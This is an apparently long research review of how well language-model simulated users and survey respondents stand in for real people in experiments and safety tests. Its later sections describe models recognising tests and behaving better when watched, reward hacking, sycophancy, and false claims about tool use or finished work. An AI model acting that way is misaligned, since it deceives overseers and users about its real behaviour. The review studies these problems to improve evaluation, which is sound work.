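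Some invented numbers show how this creates an effect from nothing. Suppose the coaches are equally good, and either one satisfies 40% of athletes and 70% of less active men. If the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 30% of the time with the general one, satisfaction will be

technical coach: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46%

general coach: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 70 = 61%

The general coach appears to be 15 points better. Adding more simulated users won't help, because they can all change in the same way.

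Lin and colleagues check for the problem by asking simulated users about things the treatment shouldn't be able to change, such as race or citizenship. If 50% of simulated users belong to some group in one condition and 70% in the other, the two conditions no longer have the same population. The researchers measure the gap by adding up the absolute differences across all possible answers and halving the total, which gives 0.2 here. Chance alone makes the figure slightly positive, so a small value doesn't prove there is a problem.

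The experiments tested several models on two kinds of study. In one, a leading statement came before a political survey question. In the other, an AI agent praised or criticized a book or film, and the simulated user then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Most experiments simulated 100 people 30 times in each condition. The simulated users' traits differed between conditions across models and datasets, but the size of the difference varied widely.

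Stronger models may be more prone to this because they are better at predicting what kind of person fits a conversation, though the evidence is mixed. Two of the smaller, older models showed little change in the film study, but one of them showed a particularly large change in the survey.

Adding more detail to the simulated user's profile partly fixes this. The researchers ask the simulated user an extra question in both conditions, choose one of the two answers at random, add it to both profiles, and repeat the test. This steadily reduced the gap in the survey study but worked less reliably in conversations. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome helped more than standard details such as income and education, which sometimes widened the gap at first.

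The argument is convincing, but some of the test results have another possible explanation. A real person who has just read a leading political statement might also describe their ideology differently, so a shift in that answer doesn't prove that the model switched to a different person. A shift in race is much better evidence. Lin and colleagues also show that the estimated effects stabilize as the profiles grow, but they don't compare them with the effects of the same treatments on people, so the estimates could stabilize at the wrong values.

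### Simulations as pilot studies

Many of these faults matter less if a simulation only helps to plan a study of people. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Jacy Anthis acknowledges that models give answers that are biased, less varied than people's and sometimes flattering, but is optimistic about using them for cheap pilot studies. The article also suggests using them to estimate how many participants a study needs. But if the simulated effects are larger than the real ones, the researcher will recruit too few people.

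Simulated respondents can also be useful when their answers are wrong. Hazra and colleagues create 50 varied personas and read the model's reasoning before each answer. One survey asked how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past month. Some personas answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognize it, and others answered "often" because they thought they could. The question was therefore measuring confidence in recognizing AI content as well as exposure to it, and a researcher could fix it before paying human respondents. Twelve researchers who tried the team's tool on their own studies found it useful.

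In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) turn the description of a published experiment into a program that simulated participants can run through from start to finish. This exposes missing instructions and faulty procedures. They state that such runs can't replace human evidence for claims about people.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (November 2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, go further and treat simulated respondents as a convenience sample, which can be informative even if it is biased. The paper covers three foreign-policy experiments that tested whether people take more risks when a choice concerns lives lost, whether they see an incident as more hostile when more people die, and whether they discount a proposal that comes from an adversary. The human participants had decided alone, in groups of equals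 or in groups with a leader. GPT-4o played every member, read the group's messages and chose whether to reply.

For people deciding alone, the simulations led to the right conclusion in all three experiments. For groups, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons, and matched in both direction and statistical significance in four. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since guessing each direction by coin flip would get at least five of six right 11% of the time. GPT-4o's training data may also have included relevant results, because the human study dates from 2022 and the experiment on lives lost is a variation on one of the most famous in psychology.

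The simulations were no help in finding out who responds most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 possible moderators, and the human and simulated results agreed on 91, always because neither showed an effect. The simulations missed all six that were significant in people and produced eleven that weren't. (Six in 108 is about what chance would produce, so there may have been little to find.)

For the comparison with a convenience sample, Zhu and colleagues took skewed samples of the human data and added simulated answers to try to improve the estimates. This improved the estimate in 41% of 120,000 attempts, and on average the human answers alone were more accurate. Correcting simulated answers with human data takes more care than adding the two together. Their narrower recommendation, to use simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, fits their results better.

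### 530 people and their simulated twins

Developers of personalized chatbots often test them with simulated users, whose ratings decide which method looks best. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared such ratings with those of the people being simulated. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot answers for an earlier project called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which:

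- a standard Llama model
- the same model with further training on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version trained to learn each person's own preferences as well
- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt

Participants completed four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent the same opening message to all four chatbots, talked to them side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them.

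Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and own account of how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the chatbots.

| Source of the ranking | Correlation with people's overall preferences | Agreement with individual rankings | Correct favourite |
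|---|---|---|---|
| Twin reading the person's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Twin holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random guessing | | 0 | 25% |

Kendall's tau measures individual agreement. It is the share of chatbot pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.11 means the rankings agree on about 56% of pairs, 0.22 means 61%, and 0.57 means 78% or 79%.

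As a group, people preferred the two chatbots trained on PRISM ratings, then the standard model, then the one with a description in its prompt. The twins that held their own conversations reproduced this order. The other twins swapped the top two, which people's rankings didn't clearly separate. If the twins' scores were unrelated to people's, a correlation of 0.98 or more across four chatbots would occur only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But four chatbots is a small test, and the twins might do worse on ten that people find harder to tell apart.

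The twins could get the group right without knowing much about individuals because people's shared preferences were fairly weak. Compared with the standard chatbot, participants were 1.7 times as likely to rank the personally trained one first, 1.6 times as likely for the one trained on everyone's ratings, and 0.8 times as likely for the one with a description in its prompt. If everyone had those same odds, using them to draw each person's ranking at random would reproduce the group's preferences and give a tau of about 0.06. Predicting the group's overall order for everyone would give about 0.22, which equals the better twins' score. By this rough calculation, a twin with a detailed profile and four full conversations ordered the chatbots no better than a method that used no information about the individual. The twin was somewhat better at picking a person's favourite, getting 40% right,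 compared with about 33% for always naming the most popular chatbot.

The self-consistency baseline of 0.57 measures how well people's rankings match their own ratings of the same conversations, given in the same session. It is a fair ceiling for the twins that read those conversations, but too strict for the twins that held their own, since a person who went back and discussed something else might also prefer a different chatbot. Even the twins that read the original conversations scored far below it. That may be acceptable to a company choosing one chatbot for everyone, but not to one testing whether personalization works, which needs to know what suits each person.

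Much of the twins' choice depended on the order in which the chatbots appeared. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so each position should have won 25% of the time. People ranked the last chatbot best slightly more often than that, 28.6% of the time. The twins that held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. Randomizing the order mostly averages out this bias across the group, but the bias still makes individual predictions worse. If a developer always listed the new model first, that model would probably win whatever its quality.

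The twins shared some of people's less welcome preferences, including for longer answers and for sycophancy, which here means flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with 2.25 more points out of 100 in people's ratings. Further training on PRISM ratings had made the chatbots about half a point more sycophantic. It had also made them behave more like a friend than a tool, which people rated more highly too.

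A perfect simulation of these ratings would therefore still teach a model to flatter. (GPT-5.4 scored the chatbots' traits, so these figures depend on another model's idea of flattery.)

When the twins held their own conversations, they often chose familiar subjects such as remote work or a universal basic income. Only people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK or very recent news. The twins' conversations also varied much less than people's, especially on emotional wellbeing, the subject on which people's conversations varied most. Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt and a model that is now old, and they expect more advanced simulators to do better. A model with more recent knowledge would be better able to bring up the news, but it might still avoid sensitive subjects.

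The twins wrote polished messages, repeated details from their profiles and praised the chatbots far more than people did. This also changed how the chatbots behaved. In conversations with people, a more flattering message from either side tended to bring a more flattering reply, so flattery built up. In conversations with twins, a more flattering message from the twin made the chatbot's next reply slightly less flattering. A developer who tested only on twins could miss how a chatbot and a real user encourage each other's flattery.

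## When language models play the user in a conversation

An unrealistic message from a simulated user changes the system's reply, which changes the simulated user's next message, and so on, whereas an unrealistic answer from a simulated respondent affects only that answer. In Kirk and colleagues' study, for instance, flattery built up between chatbots and people but not between chatbots and simulated twins.

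Tests with simulated users have four parts: a hidden goal, a simulated user, the system under test and a scorer. The hidden goal specifies what the simulated user wants and knows. The simulated user writes a message, the system replies without seeing the goal, and they take turns until the simulated user stops or reaches a limit. The scorer then rates the conversation or checks its result. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system has to lack some of the user's information, because otherwise it could finish the task without a conversation. The difficulty of the test therefore depends partly on how quickly the simulated user shares that information.

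In Yao and colleagues' shop test, the user's goal is set out in writing, and a program scores the result by checking a database. Safety audits leave more to the models. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, comes with more than 170 short scenario descriptions, including one about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a model called the auditor uses the description to invent the user, write the tested system's instructions and hold the conversation. A judge model then scores the transcript.

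### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with language models as the patients. Each simulated patient received a scenario and the same two questions as the human participants, and had to consult one of the three assistants before answering. The researchers ran all ten scenarios ten times with each assistant, for 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Right course of action | At least one relevant condition |
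|---|---|---|
| Assistants given the whole scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients using an assistant | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People using an assistant | Under 44.2% | Under 34.5% |

People without an assistant chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and were better at naming relevant conditions. Across all groups, people chose the right course 43% of the time, compared with 57% for simulated patients. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated patients and compared their result with the 43% would report a 14-point benefit that real people didn't get.

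The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. If each patient had an independent 40% chance of choosing correctly, ten runs would be all correct or all incorrect only about 0.6% of the time. Running a scenario ten times therefore gave the researchers little more information than running it once.

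The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the assistant, an increase from 0% to 100% in simulated patients' accuracy corresponded to an increase of only 33 percentage points in people's accuracy, give or take 25. The relationship was even weaker for the other two assistants, and there was no sign of one for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per assistant, but they give developers no reason to rely on the simulation.

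The human transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. People also had trouble using the replies. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers. Of the conditions the assistants suggested, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions people listed, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

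Small differences in wording could matter a lot. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the assistant told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Tests with simulated patients who all describe a headache in much the same way could easily miss such a failure.

These assistants date from 2024, and the researchers tried only one simple way of simulating patients. A better simulator might behave more like real patients, but its developers would have to show that by comparing it with real people.

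### Simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 Prolific workers with 31 simulators on 165 airline and shop tasks. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, served all of them. To measure how closely a simulator behaved like people, the researchers took the rate of some habit in the simulator (M) and in people (H), and calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The overall index averages the scores for four such groups of habits with two others, one for ratings of the agent and one for the agent's success rate. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people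 were compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

Several simulators did much better at reproducing how often the agent succeeded. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and averaged the gaps. GPT-4o had the lowest error, 0.096, or about 10 percentage points. Separate groups of people differed from each other by 0.081, too close to GPT-4o's error to tell the two apart with confidence. Yet GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with people's 87.4. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most lifelike simulator overall, had a larger error of 0.119.

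As in Li and Ji's climate study, a simulator's realism was a poor guide to whether it gave the right result. A simulator with a low error can still be wrong on individual tasks, because mistakes on different tasks can cancel out within a level of difficulty. Most general-purpose simulators inflated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

"Success" here means passing the program's database check, and customers often disagreed with the result. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed. Customers can overlook a wrong booking, so they aren't always right either. Model ratings don't resolve the disagreement, because GPT-5.1 scored the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale for overall performance and 55% of the scale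 for human-likeness.

The gap between simulated users and real customers may be larger than these figures show. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the worker had played the role properly. This allows a fair comparison on the same task, but an airline also has to serve customers who ignore its questions.

Prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more naturally didn't help much. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the error in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers tested a single prompt on 50 tasks, so other prompts might do better.

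The choice of simulator can also change the result by more than the difference between two competing agents. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched simulators between releases might easily mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

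To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks based on how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. They took three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the gap between simulated and human success rates averaged 15.1 points across the six levels. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

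Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably possible with simulated customers too. This doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks.

In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap across levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference in success between the dialects reached 19 points, though the smaller group had only 22 participants.

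The evidence that the gap varies by country is weaker. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points in a group of 40 people. The agent's success rates also didn't differ significantly between countries.

Simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or left part of it out. A good agent has to allow for such mistakes, but a developer who saw only the failures with simulated customers would concentrate on the agent's own errors.

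### Pushback: the right level or the right effect

A simulator can match how often people do something without matching what makes them do it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user stated. Each simulator read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A judge model then decided whether each real and simulated message pushed back, for example by disputing what the assistant had said.

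| Who replied | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Effect of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | +12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | +8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | +6.4 points |

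The row for real users covers the 1,777 conversations used in the comparison with Luna. Real users' rates were within about a point of these in the conversations used for the other simulators, though there were only about 200 conversations for each of the three Claude models.

Sonnet 5.5 is much worse than Luna at reproducing how often users push back. Compared with real users in the same conversations, its pushback rate was 28.6 points too high after a challenge and 23.6 points too high after an endorsement. Because these errors were nearly equal, the estimated difference in pushback between a challenge and an endorsement was only 5 points too large. Luna's errors were smaller, at 6.6 and 18.9 points, but so unequal that this difference disappeared.

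Sonnet 5.5 would therefore be a reasonable choice for testing whether a more confrontational assistant provokes more pushback, but it would overstate the total amount of pushback almost threefold. Luna's total was closer to people's, but its results would wrongly suggest that confrontation makes no difference. Haiku 4.5's total was the most accurate, but its estimated effect of confrontation was too imprecise to distinguish from either Luna's or people's.

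Luna seemed to respond mainly to whether the assistant was right. When a judge considered the assistant's position correct, Luna pushed back after 21% of the assistant's challenges and 16% of its endorsements. When the judge considered it incorrect, these figures rose to 49% and 58%. Real users' rates rose by only about 5 points in each case. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

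The size of Luna's error depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21% of its messages said the assistant had misread the request, often with the words "I meant". Huang estimates that about half of these were a way of insisting. Counting that half as pushback would reduce the shortfall in Luna's effect from 12 points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them would remove it.

Another reason for caution is that the judge was itself a language model and missed many disagreements in a public test set. Conversations also weren't randomly assigned to include challenges or endorsements, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The pattern across simulators is more convincing than any single percentage.

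Attempts to correct Luna show that its overall rate of pushback and the effect of a challenge on that rate can also change separately. Giving it examples of real users' replies brought the overall rate closer to people's, but a challenge still made no difference. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, raised the effect to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in that sample. But Luna still disputed about half of the challenges that a judge considered wrong, almost as many as before. The effect grew mostly because Luna pushed back less often when the assistant endorsed opinions that the judge considered wrong (41% of the time, down from 57%).

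### Four habits that distort safety tests

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) lists eight ways simulated users can differ from real ones, including spelling mistakes and how much they know. The table gives the likely effects of the four habits that matter most for safety tests.

| Habit | Tests of sycophancy | Tests of medical advice | Tests with vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating too readily | The model faces too little angry or stubborn pressure | Questions and instructions seem easier to follow | The model rarely meets evasion or refusal |
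| Telling everything | The model gets facts that a one-sided account would omit | Diagnosis becomes too easy | The model can allow for risks that real users don't mention |
| Knowing too much | Pressure comes mainly when the model is wrong | The patient can spot the right suggestion | The user rejects bad advice that a real person might follow |
| Never leaving | Long arguments continue after most people would have stopped | The test misses people who stop after a bad first reply | Upsetting the user seems to carry no risk of losing them |

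The airline tests contain a clear example of excessive cooperation. When the agent found the wrong reservation, a human customer bluntly repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation anyway. Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators are too agreeable and Huang's finding that most push back too often can both be true, because they studied different situations. The same simulator can be too patient about a lost booking and too quick to correct a claim about black holes.

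Simulated users also tend to volunteer information. Asked for a name and postcode, a person returning an air purifier typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and finished the task in eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. An agent that guesses missing details would not need to guess with a customer like that, so the test could miss the problem.

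Simulated users that know too much make sycophancy tests unreliable. These tests need a user who holds on to a false belief and presses the model to agree. If the simulated user corrects the belief unprompted, or drops it as soon as the model explains the facts, the model never has to resist pressure. Researchers can instruct the simulator to keep insisting, but then their instructions, rather than the simulator, determine how persistent the users are.

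Simulated users also stay in conversations that real people would leave. Most studies can't measure this, because paid participants with an assigned task don't leave early either. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

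The simulated messages were 0.40 steps too close to a purchase for customers who never paid, and 0.09 steps too close for those who did. Among non-buyers, 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase 75% of the time, and real ones 45%. Training a sales agent on these simulated customers would teach it that pressure works better than it does.

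Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error to a fifth of its earlier size, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, so Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because part of the remaining difference may be impossible for any simulator to predict. Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, half of customers reply keenly and later buy, while the other half reply coolly and leave. A simulator that replies keenly half the time matches this group exactly, but it has no way to predict who will buy, so its messages will look too keen for the non-buyers and not keen enough for the buyers. The original simulator's excess interest is better evidence of a flaw, since it appeared in both groups.

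### Vulnerable users and what they leave out

Some advice is safe for most people but dangerous for a few, and the model may be unable to tell which kind of person is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

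OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. When the profile described a highly vulnerable person, the rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the same answers. For people with low vulnerability, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly. A scorer given only the conversation can therefore miss the harm.

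In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose either facts that professionals considered relevant or facts that regular chatbot users said they would mention. Even with five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable people rose to just under 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The two ways of choosing gave similar results because the top five facts were mostly the same.

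Real users probably disclose less than this. More than half of the first messages that Bean and colleagues read closely were incomplete, although the participants had the symptoms in writing. Kempermann and colleagues tested only single messages, so a good assistant could not ask about the person's circumstances. They also didn't check o3's ratings against experts' ratings. A judge that reads about someone's debts and illness may mark down any answer, so the direction of the change is more convincing than its size.

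A test of such advice should give the scorer the whole profile but let the simulated user reveal only what a similar real person would. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) instead introduces a test that assumes the model already knows the user's profile, so it can show whether a model uses the information but not whether it would ask for it.

### When the system recognises the test

A model can also recognise that a simulated conversation is a test, and may then behave better than it would with real users. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in real conversations.

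If a model suspects a test in a share r of conversations,

observed misbehaviour = (1 − r) × rate when it suspects nothing + r × rate when it suspects a test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each misbehave 1% of the time when they suspect a test. When they don't suspect one, model A misbehaves 6% of the time and model B 10%. If A suspects 10% of tests and B suspects 80%, A will misbehave in 5.5% of tests and B in only 2.8%. B will look about twice as safe as A even though it is more dangerous, and running more conversations won't correct the error.

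More natural messages don't necessarily solve the problem. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an attempt to improve Petri with a second model that imitated real users' messages. A judge compared the first message of each audit with a real one. It took the simulated message for the real one 47% of the time, up from 23%, when 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But the complete conversations looked no more real than before. The judge often mentioned the harmful subject or a story that developed too neatly. It was suspicious of harmful subjects in real conversations too, but rarely of how those conversations developed. (*Measuring eval awareness* warns that this way of measuring realism is fragile.)

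Even a perfect simulated user may not be enough for some tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. This is less of a problem for tests with vulnerable users, because people do bring crises and delusions to chatbots.

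Researchers can't rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. Petri's scoring rules, which *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces, give the top score for awareness when a model explicitly says it is being tested. Reflection acknowledges in its report on Beam that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. Anthropic expects more realistic audits to reduce unspoken awareness too, but has no concrete evidence yet of how much.

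It is also unclear how often awareness changes behaviour. In the GPT-5.2 study, a judge was more likely to conclude that awareness had affected the model's decisions in alignment evaluations than in simulations based on real use. But researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program gave an auditor real instructions, tools and code for tests of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score. The share of comparisons in which the audit passed for real rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the model cheated about as often as before. The model may not hide this kind of cheating, or it may still have recognised most of the tests. Audits that continue real conversations seem much harder to recognise, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026).

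### Where simulated users are useful

Dou and colleagues provide the best evidence for using simulated users to compare systems. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 Mechanical Turk workers got help from one of nine assistants with a maths problem or a piece of writing. When the simulator had a detailed profile of the worker, the rank correlation between ratings from simulated conversations and people's ratings was 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without the profile. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 or $6.50 for a human one.

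Those correlations may be hard to match for a new product. The researchers built each profile from the human conversation that the simulator then imitated, and a new product has no such conversations. In the writing task, people also rated all but two weak assistants similarly, so much of the correlation may come from identifying those two.

A clearer advantage is that simulated users can be reused. Dou and colleagues then tested 18 assistants on the same problems with the same simulated users. With people, they would have had to recruit a new group for each round, and differences between the groups could have obscured differences between the assistants.

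Simulated users can also create situations that researchers can't ethically or practically arrange with people. Researchers can't, for example, recruit 100 people at the start of a manic episode and randomly assign them to chatbots. A simulation can show that a plausible series of messages leads a chatbot to encourage someone to stop taking their medicine, and one such conversation is enough to justify further investigation. It won't show how often the chatbot harms people in manic episodes.

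Failures are often more informative than successes in these tests. If an assistant gives bad advice to a polite patient who has described every symptom, it will probably do no better with a confused one. Good advice to the polite patient is weaker evidence, because the confused one may still get bad advice. But a developer should read the conversation before blaming the assistant, because Seshadri and colleagues attributed 40% of the failures they examined to the simulated customer.

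To choose between systems, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. Using several simulators in the first step shows whether the ranking depends on one model's quirks, but it doesn't protect against habits the simulators share, such as telling the agent everything at the start.

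## Testing a simulator against people and correcting its results

An airline that has used simulated customers to narrow twenty agents down to two could then test both on people and ignore the simulation. This is safe, but with a good simulator the airline might have been able to recruit fewer people or cover more kinds of booking. To find out how good the simulator is, the airline has to test it against people too.

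### Fixing the claim and the tolerable error

The test starts with a written claim and the largest error that would leave the decision unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the airline will release an agent only if fewer than 5% of customers end up with a wrong booking. If the rate among simulated customers is 3%, the simulator could underestimate the real rate by almost 2 points without changing the decision, but at 4.8%, an underestimate of 0.2 points would change it.

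Ruling out small errors in a simulator requires testing many people. If the true rate is about 4%, a test of roughly 370 people can estimate it to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.2 points takes about 37,000 people, and an airline that had already tested that many would not need a simulator.

If the claim is that one agent makes fewer wrong bookings than another, the tolerable error applies to the difference between them.

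Researchers should also decide in advance which trivial forecasts the simulator has to beat. Shao and colleagues found that a prediction of no effect would often have passed the same test as GPT-4's predictions. When the simulator predicts a level rather than an effect, last year's figure is a natural forecast to compare it with.

### Choosing the people to compare with

| Human reference | Advantages | Weaknesses | Best suited to |
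|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in role play | Known goals; random assignment; same tasks as the simulator | No real need; few vulnerable people | Effects and rankings on scripted tasks |
| Recruited target users | The right people, sometimes with their own problems; random assignment | Slow and expensive; volunteers may differ from other users | Levels, and effects that depend on expertise or need |
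| Logs of real conversations | Real needs and consequences; people who leave early | Goals and outcomes often unknown; no random assignment; some users missing | Levels, and how users write and react |

Crowdworkers are the easiest people to recruit, but a simulator that behaves like them doesn't necessarily behave like real customers. If the simulator's success rate is within 3 percentage points of the crowdworkers' rate, and the crowdworkers' rate is within 8 points of real customers', the simulator's rate could differ from real customers' by as much as 11 points. Most published tests of simulated users measure only the gap between the simulator and crowdworkers.

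A company with logs can use them as a reference for how often customers leave out details or give up. To compare two agents, it can recruit customers and assign them to the agents at random, because logs alone can't show that an agent's behaviour caused a customer's reaction. Huang's comparison of pushback can't show this either.

### What old public conversations can predict

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's chat logs. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which tested whether a public collection of conversations could replace those logs. The test used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let others read their chats.

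Sheahan and Carroll's method needs no simulated user. They took about 100,000 of the conversations, removed the final reply from each, and had each of five newer OpenAI models write a new one. A judge model then checked the new replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content, encouraging emotional reliance, and lying about tool use. They compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT conversations, which they estimated from around 200,000 or more conversations per model.

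The predictions were accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. Real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. The correlation was 0.65. A predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 900, which is useful for deciding what to investigate but too imprecise for most release decisions.

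Rankings of models based on WildChat also only roughly matched those from real use. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their rates in each setting, and the rank correlation averaged 0.57. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covers three of the five models, reports that WildChat correctly predicted the better model in 63.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

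Predictions from recent private conversations were better than those from WildChat. For those three models, they were typically off by a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. But for GPT-5.4, they were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate in eight of 11 categories. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the predicted one.

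WildChat was a much poorer guide to agent-related failures. For six such categories, including false claims about finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people in 2023 rarely gave a chatbot long tasks with many tools.

The study has other limits:

- **Rare failures.** A failure has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample even once.
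- **Excluded users.** The real conversations left out business customers, temporary chats and anything with a file attached, so the study can't show how well WildChat predicts misbehaviour there.
- **One reply.** A single new reply can't show how the user would have reacted to it, so the method would miss flattery that builds up over a conversation.
- **A shared judge.** The same judge model produced the predicted and the real rates. If it overlooks a kind of deception, both rates will be too low and the prediction will still look accurate.

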